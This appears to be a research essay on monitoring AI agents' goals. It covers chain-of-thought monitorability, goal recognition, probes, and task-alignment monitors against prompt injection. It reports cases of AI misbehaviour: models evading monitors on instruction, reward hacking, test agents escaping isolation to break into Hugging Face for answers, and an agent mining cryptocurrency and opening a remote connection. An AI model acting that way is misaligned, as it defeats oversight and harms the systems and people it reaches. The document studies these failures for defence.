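*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters). Astra's decline looks mainly like a loss of coverage. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than its predecessor's and contained more phrases of unclear meaning, but was still generally understandable.

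When the monitor saw only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But it generally scored lower on Astra when it could see everything. The blogger Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra was also better than Sol at evading monitors when instructed to, and that its November successor was better still in some tests.

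### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI's main explanation is that Astra can do much more without writing anything down. The AI Security Institute tested this by having models answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Sol could solve about half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. Astra reached the same success rate on problems that take 30.9 minutes, although some of them may have appeared in its training data. If a model can solve half-hour problems without written reasoning, the reasoning it does write shows much less of its work.

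OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. It also found that Astra's control over the content of its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and that this increase correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. It was quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase.

Critics doubt that last point. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that recurrent depth, a technique used to improve Astra, also makes the model reveal less of its thinking. Recurrent depth lets a model process the same text several times before it writes anything. This gives it more room to reason internally, the kind of change Korbak and colleagues had warned about.

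Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the decline to a combination of other factors. Better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They also increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from pressure.

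The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed. The decline was larger than earlier trends suggested, and reinforcement learning increased Astra's control over its reasoning, although it had seemed to reduce that control in earlier models. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when they knew they were being monitored.

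The disagreement even divides people who had warned about the problem together. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said it was extremely concerning that Astra could solve hard problems without written reasoning. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that he and Pachocki both co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues.

A later study supports parts of both explanations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but OpenAI concludes that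 models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The cause matters because a company can reverse a design choice more easily than it can give up greater capability. If OpenAI's explanation is right, other developers will probably face the same decline whatever architecture they choose.

OpenAI and the news site Transformer also disagree about how much the decline matters for Astra itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Transformer replies that this evidence is hard to trust when the model often recognizes that it is being tested and reveals less of its reasoning. Both agree that developers need ways to check a model's goals that do not rely on the model's own account.

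### Inferring the goal from actions

One way is goal recognition, which means working out an agent's goal from what it does. It starts with a list of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each one is. After each action, Bayes' rule updates those estimates:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

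Take a CoinRun level in which the coin sits on a ledge behind the agent. The monitor considers two goals, reaching the end of the level and getting the coin, and starts by treating them as equally likely. An agent heading for the end would move right with a probability of 0.8 at each step. An agent heading for the coin would do so with a probability of 0.3, perhaps to get around an obstacle. If the agent keeps moving right, the estimates change as follows:

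| Moves right | Likelihood if the goal is the end | Likelihood if the goal is the coin | Probability that the goal is the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.027 | 95% |

After three actions, the monitor reaches 95% confidence without access to the agent's reasoning or internal activity. If the agent's stated goal was the coin, this is good evidence that the statement is wrong.

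But the agent has already taken those three actions. A household robot whose subgoals last 36 seconds each would take 108 seconds to complete three, long enough to put something flammable on a hot stove. Motor commands arrive much faster, but each one provides very little evidence about the goal. If a certain type of command had a probability of 0.51 under one goal and 0.49 under the other, the monitor would need about 3,700 commands on average to reach 95% confidence, or about 74 seconds at 50 commands a second.

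The example also makes the monitor's task easier by starting with equal odds, because harmful goals should be rare. If the monitor began with a 1% probability that the robot had the harmful goal, the same three actions would raise it only to 16%. Reaching 95% would take eight such actions in a row. And if both goals required the robot to walk down the same corridor, its actions there would not help the monitor distinguish them.

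The list of candidate goals also has to include the correct one. Langosco and colleagues, who use the same rule in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, point out that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right. Both goals would produce the same behaviour in an ordinary level, so the researchers needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better explanation. A monitor of a deployed agent usually can't change the environment to run such experiments.

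Finally, monitoring requires an estimate of how likely the agent's behaviour would be under each possible goal. One common method assumes that the probability of an agent following a course of action rises exponentially with the reward it would bring under that goal. Another is to train a separate agent for each goal and observe what it does, but Langosco and colleagues say that computing the likelihoods this way is impractical.

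### Summarizing actions into purposes

A language model can infer an agent's purpose from its behaviour without a fixed list of goals. In hierarchical summarization, the model summarizes each interaction, then combines the summaries into an account of what the agent seems to be doing. For example, it might summarize *open the photo folder*, *create a new folder* and *copy the files* as "gathering the user's photos for upload". A monitor could then compare that summary with the stated subgoal.

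*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* tested this approach on agents that had agreed to carry out malicious requests, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords. Monitors that checked the agent step by step detected an average of 77% of the malicious tasks. Hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%, and the gain was larger for the stronger of the two monitoring models.

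The 77% figure counts only malicious tasks, so it gives no false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every task would score 100%.

The same study shows that an agent's stated purpose can help a monitor detect harm that the commands alone don't reveal. In one task, an agent copied a user's photos to an upload folder so that someone could steal them later. A monitor that read only the commands rated the copying harmless, but it flagged the task when it could also read the agent's reasoning, which described the transfer as stealthy. On average, though, access to the reasoning helped only modestly, and even that may overstate its value, because monitors that received the reasoning were also shown the user's malicious instruction.

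These agents were openly following a user's orders, so the results are weak evidence of how well summaries would expose an agent whose own account was misleading. Hiding the stated goal from the summarizer would probably help. Otherwise, a subgoal such as "back up the photos" could lead it to describe suspicious copying as a backup.

### Reading internal activity with probes

A probe looks for evidence in the network itself. Researchers usually train one in four steps:

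1. They run the model on many cases where they know the answer, such as some in which it is cheating and some in which it is not.
2. For each case, they record the activity of part of the network as a list of numbers, h.
3. They fit a small classifier that gives each number a weight, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups.
4. They test the classifier on cases they did not use for training.

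The simplest version calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose h is (2, 1), the weights are (1.5, −1) and b is −1. The weighted sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% probability of cheating. Real probes may use thousands of numbers, but the calculation is still fast enough to repeat at every step.

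A probe of the agent's internal activity does not depend on what the agent writes, which makes it attractive as chains of thought become less informative. OpenAI lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating. However, a probe's signal is hard to interpret when the model is used outside the setting in which researchers trained the probe.

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained language models on different mixtures of harmless examples and examples of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Their probe learned to distinguish the internal activity of models trained on the two kinds of data. They then placed the models in a text-based household simulator with added loopholes, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely declaring the task complete.

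The model trained only on reward hacking had the highest average probe score, but a model trained on a mixture exploited the loopholes more. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score identifies an underlying tendency that leads to cheating only under certain conditions. An agent with a high score may do nothing wrong if no loophole is available. A score that indicates reward hacking when a model is only writing text therefore means something different when the model acts as an agent.

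They also tested how well the score predicted the agent's next action. When they flagged the 20% of steps that looked riskiest, the probe alone caught 19.7% of all undesirable next actions, about as many as random flagging would catch. The share rose to 30.6% when they added information about the situation and entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty over its next word. Over half of the next actions were undesirable, so even a perfect monitor could have caught only about 38% with that many flags.

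The probe was much better at predicting explicit cheating. It caught 67.9% of those actions. Adding the other information reduced this to about 60% but slightly improved another measure of accuracy, which covers all possible thresholds. Cheating was rare, at 184 actions in about 7,300 steps. Flagging a fifth of the steps would produce about 1,470 flags, of which only about 125, or one in twelve, would be correct. These figures come from one family of models, and the pattern was weaker in the other two that Wilhelm and Kao tested.

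A probe also cannot find information that the network does not contain. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a CoinRun agent that could ask a supervisor for help. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. This absence would be useful evidence against a claim that the agent was pursuing the coin, but the internal state gave no early warning that the agent was about to miss it.

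Different parts of one agent may contain different goals. The CoinRun agent studied by Langosco and colleagues had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a particular location. A probe of the critic alone could have identified a goal that was present in the network but did not determine the agent's actions.

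### What an imperfect goal report adds

Stated goals still have some value despite these problems. Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be a valuable safety layer even if it is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. The same argument applies to decoded pictures and written subgoals, and we can use Bayes' rule to estimate roughly how much they could help.

Suppose 1% of an agent's goals are harmful, and a goal monitor raises an alarm for 60% of the harmful goals and 10% of the harmless ones. An alarm then raises the probability of a harmful goal from 1% to about 6%, which is hardly enough to justify stopping the agent. But if the agent then takes actions like those in the goal-recognition example, the probability reaches 95% after six actions, instead of eight without the alarm. For the household robot, that would save 72 seconds. A weak goal report can therefore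 justify watching the agent more closely or running a more demanding check.

The absence of an alarm is less informative. In this example, it lowers the probability of a harmful goal from 1% to about 0.4%, because the monitor misses so many harmful goals. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that a language model's openly harmful chain of thought is a clear warning, but a harmless-looking one is not strong evidence of safety when the model can do the task without writing its reasoning down.

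They also suggest ways to test whether the stated reasoning affects the model's answer. Researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the reasoning may have little influence on the decision. Researchers can also check whether the passages a monitor flags as important stand out in the network's internal activity.

The calculation assumes that the alarm and the actions provide independent evidence once the goal is known. If a faulty camera hides a person from both the goal decoder and the program that summarizes the robot's behaviour, their matching reports of an empty room count as only one piece of evidence.

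## Which harms show in a subgoal

Even an accurate subgoal reveals only some of the harm an agent might do. Suppose a monitor always receives the subgoal a household robot is really pursuing. The monitor can catch "put the phone in the sink" if the sink is full of water, because achieving that subgoal damages the phone. But "heat the potato" doesn't reveal that the robot is about to microwave a metal spoon along with it.

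The value of goal monitoring depends on which kinds of harm an agent is likely to cause. A subgoal can reveal a harmful target, a means that gives the agent access or resources beyond its task, or a departure from the assigned task. It is much less likely to reveal side effects, careless execution, omissions, harm the agent does not foresee, or harm spread over many goals that are each acceptable on their own.

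### Two standards for judging a goal

A harmful target is the easiest case for a monitor that works from a list of harms, such as EMBGuard's seven types of physical hazard. The same list applies to any task but, like a written safety rule, covers only the harms its designers thought of.

The other standard is the user's objective. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) propose asking "Does this serve the intended tasks?" instead of "Is this harmful?" Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday, and the agent reads a travel site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to summarize the user's chat history and send it to the attacker. A list of harms is unlikely to include summarizing a chat, but doing so has nothing to do with planning a holiday.

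*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of security tools that Meta uses in its own products. One of them, an experimental monitor called AlignmentCheck, gives a language model the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps, and the agent's latest action with the reasoning behind it. The model then decides whether the action pursues an unrelated goal. It does not receive web pages and other tool outputs directly, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions for the monitor as well as the agent.

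Task Shield, the system that Jia and colleagues built, is closer to a pure goal monitor because it checks the agent's written plans as well as its tool calls:

1. A language model extracts the user's tasks from the conversation.
2. It extracts every instruction in the agent's messages and in the outputs of its tools.
3. It scores how much each instruction e contributes to each user task t, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores: c(e) = Σₜ s(e, t).
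4. If the total is 0, the shield warns the agent and reminds it of the user's tasks. If the instruction is a tool call, the shield also blocks it.

Suppose the user has asked for a flight and a hotel. A search for beach hotels might score 0 for the flight and 0.9 for the hotel, so it passes. Sending the chat history to a stranger scores 0 for both, so the shield blocks it. The rule is lenient because an instruction passes if it contributes even slightly to one task.

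Both systems did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as booking travel and handling bank payments. In these tests, attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, Task Shield cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed during these attacks from 50.08% to 69.79%.

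Chennabasappa and colleagues applied AlignmentCheck to recorded runs from ten models. It reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, stopping about one in ten tasks that the agents would otherwise have finished. On Meta's own test of 600 scenarios, half of them attacks, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of successful hijackings with a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

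These results are good evidence that a monitor can detect a departure from the task when an outsider inserts an unrelated goal. They are weaker evidence that it can detect a departure that happens without an attacker, because the change may be more gradual and the new goal may be related to the old one.

AlignmentCheck's designers accepted some missed harms to keep false alarms down. They instructed the model to pass doubtful cases and never to flag an action such as "wait", so if a user asks an agent to cancel a dangerous order and the agent simply waits, AlignmentCheck will approve. Judging actions by the user's objective also offers little protection when the user asks for something harmful.

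### Unauthorized means to an assigned end

An agent can also pursue its assigned task in a way that nobody authorized. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

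*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

The models were still trying to complete their assignment. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that they sought secret information they could use in the evaluation instead of developing solutions themselves. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the tests. In its public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI discusses reward hacking and difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the explanation.

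Neither standard handles this case well. A list of harms would presumably include breaking into computer systems, but the models were assigned to practise such attacks, so a monitor using the list would also have flagged legitimate test work. A monitor that judges actions by the user's objective could allow the theft, because stealing the answers helps an agent pass the test and so could count as a contribution under Task Shield's rule.

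The break-in was wrong because the models had no permission to attack those systems. To detect this, a monitor needs to know which systems, accounts and data the agent may use. The subgoal also has to include the agent's method. "Get the answers from Hugging Face's database" would be an obvious warning, but "gather information for the task" would not. OpenAI reports that its production monitors would have flagged the incident as unsafe, though they were not limited to reading subgoals.

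Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, propose a standard that could include such limits. Their monitor compares an agent's behaviour with a profile of what an organization deployed it to do, including the tools and data it may use. The profile combines the organization's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organization's policies take priority. An AI travel agent that analysed malicious code at a user's request would serve the user's objective but exceed its role.

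The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.949 on more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. The improvement was much larger on its developers' own benchmark, where F1 for recognizing requests outside an agent's role rose from 8% with the raw configuration to 76% with the profile. However, a profile is only as good as the policies behind it, so someone must already have written down that the agent has to stay inside its test environment.

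An earlier incident at the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to classify. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a language-model agent for programming and other tool-based work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker.

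The violations kept happening, so the team compared the times of the firewall alerts with the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that caused it. The agent had used Alibaba's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The incident drew wider attention in March 2026 through coverage such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

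A monitor using either standard should be able to flag a subgoal such as "mine cryptocurrency", because mining diverts resources and contributes nothing to a programming task. But the evidence in *Let It Flow* comes from network traffic and tool calls, so it does not show that a readable subgoal would have revealed the mining. A check on outgoing connections detected the behaviour without using information about the agent's goals, although the team had to search the logs to learn that the agent was responsible.

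### Drifting from the task by doing nothing

Agents can also depart from a task gradually, without an attacker or a forbidden shortcut. This is called goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it by putting language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's main goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. It first had to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to the main goal and sell its high-emission stocks.

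Arike and colleagues separated drift through actions from drift through inaction. The first score compares how much of the available money the agent put into the right stocks with how much it put there in a baseline run without competing pressures. If the share was 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The second score covers stocks that the agent should have sold:

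drift through inaction = share of wrong stocks at the end of the test − share at the end of the baseline

If wrong stocks made up 45% of the fund after the test and 5% after the baseline, the score would be 0.40. Negative results count as zero for both scores.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions, most clearly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without added pressure to keep pursuing profit, its score for actions stayed near zero, while its score for inaction rose as the initial profit-seeking phase got longer. The agent had largely returned to buying the right stocks but had not sold enough of the wrong ones.

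Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goals at the end of each run, and models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal. A stated goal can therefore help detect drift, although the agents made these statements after their decisions.

Newer models drift less under direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2025 in the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal. However, many of the models drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. This could matter for systems in which agents hand work to one another.

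In the hardest of these handovers, the agent was supposed to return to maximizing profit after a long period of minimizing emissions. Most models identified the correct goal and invested each quarter's new money in profitable stocks, but they kept the low-emission stocks they had bought earlier. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. A goal monitor would have found the right goal and purchases that matched it, because the models' error was failing to sell the old stocks.

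Some of this apparent drift may come from misunderstanding. In a related test, GPT-5-mini drifted when it was not clearly told that it had to reinvest existing holdings, but stayed on course when it was. The experiment also measures failure to follow instructions rather than harm, but omitting a required step can be harmful, as when an agent leaves a stove on. A monitor that checks one subgoal at a time would miss this error because no subgoal shows it. To catch it, the monitor would need a list of what the agent should have done by that point, or a complete plan to check for missing steps.

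### Hazards during and after a task

Tests on household tasks measure more directly how often harm comes from careless execution and omissions. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on two related skills, judging whether single actions were safe in a described environment and writing complete plans for tasks such as boiling a potato or making coffee. The models received the environment as structured text, so they did not have to recognize anything in a camera image.

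The plan test had 243 tasks, with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards in each scene. About five of the hazards could arise during the task and seven afterwards. In one example, the robot has to microwave a slice of potato on a plate. During the task, it can leave a metal spoon in the microwave or use a dirty plate. Afterwards, it can leave the microwave running or the fridge open. Every task had at least one safe solution.

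Models were much better at judging actions than at planning safely. Gemini-3-pro recognized 99.2% of the unsafe actions, but its plans were safe and successful in only 78.19% of tasks, even when it was given examples, written guidelines and a chance to revise. No other model reached 65%. Qwen3-32B had the best overall accuracy in judging single actions, 92.6%, but its plans were safe and successful in no more than about 31% of tasks.

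This suggests that a separate check could catch mistakes that the same model makes while planning. But false alarms would be a problem. Gemini-3-pro rejected 22.7% of the safe actions and Qwen3-32B rejected 6.6%. The tasks required about 22 steps on average. If errors were independent, Qwen3-32B would approve every step of a safe 22-step task only about 22% of the time (0.934²²). As with PlanGuard, the false alarm rate might be lower in ordinary use.

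Farag and colleagues also recorded when the hazards occurred, using the plans that the models had revised for safety. Averaged across models, 67% of unsafe tasks had hazards during execution, 19% had them afterwards, and 14% had both. These figures add up to 100%, so the categories must not overlap, and about 81% of unsafe tasks had at least one hazard during execution and about 33% had at least one afterwards.

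Careless execution was therefore the more common problem overall, even though the scenes contained more potential hazards after the task than during it. Gemini-3-pro was an exception, with 62% of its unsafe tasks caused by hazards left at the end. As models get better at avoiding dangerous actions, omissions may make up a larger share of the remaining failures. But these counts do not reflect severity, and an open cabinet is much less serious than a burning stove.

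A monitor that read only "microwave the potato" would miss all of these hazards. A more detailed subgoal, such as "put the plate with the metal knife in the microwave", would reveal one of them, but that subgoal is nearly the same as the action. More detailed subgoals reveal more harms but require more checks, which reduces one of the main advantages of monitoring goals.

Side effects are harder still to see in a subgoal, as with the glass beside the plate. Suppose the robot is moving a chair that is about to catch a lamp's cable. A check on movements could prevent the accident if the camera showed the cable, but otherwise the first sign of trouble would be the lamp falling.

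### Harm that no single goal contains

An agent's subgoals also cannot reveal a danger that the agent does not know about, unless the monitor knows more. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of a programming agent whose user wants to filter a customer list by email domain. The agent copies a popular example from the internet without recognizing that the code would let an attacker insert commands into the database. The subgoal is harmless and is what the user asked for, so it passes both standards.

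LlamaFirewall addresses this with CodeShield, a program that looks for insecure patterns in the code itself. On a hand-labelled sample, 96% of the code it flagged was insecure, and it caught 79% of the insecure examples. The case for limiting actions is strong here because the danger is in the code and experts already know many of the patterns to look for. When nobody knows the pattern, the harm may show only after an attack.

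Other harm is spread over many goals that are each acceptable individually. A customer-service agent might give a small refund to each person who complains. Each refund is reasonable, but thousands could empty the company's account. PlanGuard can sometimes detect steps that are dangerous only in combination, but only if they appear in the same plan. For the refunds, a running total with a spending limit would work better than judging each goal individually.

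*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall task. In one example, an agent has to identify an actress and then answer a question about her. The first search identifies her, but the agent makes three more searches about the same film. Each search looks reasonable by itself, so an observer can see the problem only by comparing the search with the task and the earlier results.

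The same researchers built a supervisor that makes this comparison while the agent works. With special training, it improved the agent's performance by 6.66 percentage points and intervened less than once per task on average. Without the training, the gain was 1.84 points, and in a system of several agents the untrained supervisor made performance worse. These tests measured wasted effort and wrong answers, not harm, but they suggest that a monitor that reads the whole history must also be good at judging it.

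The table sorts the eight kinds of harm by where a monitor could first detect them. The entries are judgements based on these cases, not measured detection rates.

| Kind of harm | Example | Visible in the subgoal? | Visible in the action? | Visible only in the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful target | Putting a phone in a sink full of water | Yes, with knowledge of the scene | Yes, but later | No |
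| Unauthorized means | Breaking into another company's systems to pass a test | Yes, if it names the means | Usually, if the monitor knows the agent's permissions | Rarely |
| Departure from the task | A travel agent sending out a user's chat history | Yes, when compared with the task | Often | Rarely |
| Side effect | A moving chair catching a lamp's cable | No | Sometimes, if sensors detect the cable | Often |
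| Careless execution | Microwaving food with a metal spoon | Only if the subgoal is very detailed | Usually, with knowledge of the scene | Sometimes |
| Omission | Leaving a stove on | No, though a whole plan may lack a step | No, because there is no action to check | Usually |
| Unforeseen harm | Copying insecure database code | No, unless the monitor recognizes the danger | Yes, if a rule covers it | If nobody knows the danger |
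| Harm spread over many goals | Thousands of small refunds | Not in any single subgoal | Not in any single action | Often, unless something tracks the total |

### An experiment to measure what goals reveal

We can't determine from these studies what share of harm is visible in goals, because the answer depends largely on the choice of test cases. Nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo give the agent a new goal, so a goal monitor could catch most of them. All the tasks in CAPSafe are harmless in themselves, so a monitor that reads only the task should catch almost nothing.

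A better experiment would start with a representative sample of an agent's real work. Researchers would record the task, the subgoals, the actions and the surroundings, and use a simulator for tasks too dangerous to run. People who had not seen the subgoals would then judge from the outcomes which runs caused harm and how serious it was. Hiding the subgoals would keep these judgements from favouring harm that is easy to spot in a subgoal.

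The researchers would then give the same monitor different information about each run:

- the subgoals alone;
- the subgoals with the assigned task and the agent's permissions;
- the subgoals with the task, the permissions and a view of the surroundings;
- the actions with the same background information, but without the subgoals;
- all of the above.

Testers would set each version of the monitor to the same false alarm rate, such as 1%, and measure how much harm it flagged in advance. If adding subgoals to the actions caught many more serious cases, that would support monitoring goals. If it made little difference, checking actions alone would be enough for that agent. Repeating the test with subgoals swapped between runs would show whether the monitor was using them.

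The experiment would need up to about 385 harmful runs to estimate the share that a monitor catches to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If one run in 100 caused harm, researchers would need about 38,500 runs in total, and many more for a reliable estimate for each of the eight kinds of harm. They should also report the results by severity, because the overall detection rate counts minor and serious harms equally. A monitor that caught the one run in which the agent planned something that would have burned down the house, but missed 100 runs in which it chipped a plate, would have a detection rate of about 1%.

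## How far actions follow from subgoals

Even when a subgoal is harmless and the monitor reads it correctly, the agent may cause harm. The worker may do damage on the way, end up somewhere else, or act on information other than the subgoal. Rewarding the worker only for reaching its subgoals, as Director does, makes these problems less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### The price of a broken vase

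Hafner and colleagues give a formula for the reward that Director's worker receives at each step. It compares the goal, g, with the state the agent has just reached, s. Both are lists of 1,024 numbers:

reward = (g/m) · (s/m)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and m is the larger of the two lengths. The reward is 1 if the state matches the goal exactly, and less if they differ.

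Suppose a state had only three numbers. The first two give a robot's position, and the third is 0 if a vase is intact and 1 if it is broken. If the manager sets the goal (10, 10, 0), the robot should end up in the far corner of the room with the vase intact, and a monitor would have no reason to flag that goal.

| State reached | g · s | m² | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal, vase intact (10, 10, 0) | 200 | 200 | 1 |
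| At the goal, vase broken (10, 10, 1) | 200 | 201 | 0.995 |
| One step short, vase intact (9, 10, 0) | 190 | 200 | 0.95 |
| One step short, vase broken (9, 10, 1) | 190 | 200 | 0.95 |

Being one step short lowers the worker's score by 0.05, about ten times the penalty for a broken vase at each scored step. Suppose the robot can either knock the vase over and arrive now, or go around it and arrive one step later. If n steps remain to be scored, breaking the vase lowers the total score by n/201, and the delay lowers it by 0.05. The worker therefore scores higher by breaking the vase if n is at most ten.

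Director's manager sets a new goal every eight steps, which is within that limit. But the worker is also trained on an estimate of the reward it would earn after those eight steps if the goal stayed the same, with each later step counting for 1% less than the one before. Over an unlimited future, breaking the vase reduces the worker's discounted reward by about 0.5, so the worker would accept a one-step delay to avoid it. It would still break the vase if going around kept it one step short for 11 steps or more, which is 0.22 seconds at 50 actions a second.

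This example is only an illustration. Director has no number reserved for vases, and whether saving a step is worth breaking one depends on how much the damage changes the state. If a broken vase changed the third number to 5 instead of 1, arriving with it broken would score only 0.89, and saving one step would never make up for the lower score.

The last two rows of the table show a more general weakness. One step short of the goal, the reward is the same whether the vase is broken or not, because a zero in the goal adds nothing to the product. The damage lowers the reward only when it makes the state longer than the goal. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this tolerance helps the agent learn, because a goal can then leave parts of the state unspecified. When they used the ordinary distance between goal and state, which penalizes every difference, the agent did substantially worse. A stricter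 reward would make the goal a better guide to the worker's behaviour, but it might make the agent less capable.

### What the manager leaves open

Director's manager also leaves much of the behaviour to the worker, such as the leg movements in Walker. For a simulated humanoid, the decoded goals showed an extended pose with open arms, and the worker made the figure jump forward energetically. Someone who saw only the pose might have expected the figure to stand still. In Pong, the manager requests a higher score, which Hafner and colleagues call "hands-off". They report that this approach is common in tasks the worker learns easily.

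As the worker improves and the goals become more distant, each goal also constrains the route less. On a grid, a robot that has to move two squares east and two north can choose among 6 shortest routes. If it has to move ten squares in each direction, there are 184,756. A monitor that approves the more distant goal approves all of these routes, including any that pass through a child's play area.

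In the variant of Director whose worker also receives task reward, goal reward has a weight of 1 and task reward a weight of 0.5. If both rewards are on the same scale, the worker gains by departing from its goal whenever doing so earns more than twice as much task reward as it loses in goal reward. This makes the 2016 warning about sub-agents with other aims more serious, because the second aim is now part of the design. But Hafner and colleagues found that the extra reward mattered less than they had expected, so designers who want informative goals can often leave it out with only a modest loss in performance.

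### The same goal means something else later

The behaviour that follows a goal also changes as the worker learns. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) addresses this in HIRO, an early agent whose manager sets goals as desired changes in the robot's position and pose. HIRO reuses old experience to save training time, but a record of what happened after a goal can mislead the manager if the current worker would respond to that goal differently.

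Their solution was to relabel the old goals:

1. Take a stored goal and the actions that followed it.
2. Make a list of ten candidate goals. One is the original goal, another is the change the robot really achieved, and the other eight are random variations on that change.
3. For each candidate, calculate how closely the current worker's actions would match the old ones.
4. Replace the stored goal with the candidate that gives the closest match.

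Suppose an early worker received the goal "5 metres east" but stumbled and covered only 2 metres. A better worker would cover all 5 metres with the same goal. If the better worker would make similar movements to the early one only when given the goal "2 metres east", HIRO relabels the old record with that goal.

For the same reason, a goal monitor that learned which goals were safe by observing the old worker could become wrong when the worker is updated, even if the manager and the goals stay the same. "Five metres east", for example, might have been harmless only because the old worker never got as far as the stairs. Engineers could relabel the monitor's records too, but relabelling is approximate and adds no information about places the old worker never reached. Director doesn't need relabelling, because both of its levels learn from imagined runs of the current agent, but a monitor trained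 on Director's real past runs would still have the problem.

### Assigned and reached states

Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, model the gap between the state a manager assigns and the state the worker reaches. They train a network to predict where the worker will be ten steps after it receives a subgoal. The network predicts a range of possible end points, which may form separate clusters. For example, a robot pushing a block might clear the path or jam the block. The manager loses reward for choosing subgoals whose predicted end points are widely scattered. It would therefore tend to choose a hallway junction that the worker reaches reliably over a narrow doorway that the worker gets through only some of the time.

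In the Ant Push test, a four-legged robot has to move a block out of its way, but if it pushes from the south, the block permanently cuts off the goal. After 1 million training steps, the sampled end points were scattered, and many lay in the hazardous area. After 3 million, far fewer did, and after 5 million, they formed a tight cluster outside it. A subgoal can therefore be a poor guide to the outcome while the worker is still learning, although these plots are only examples and don't measure the rate of dangerous pushes.

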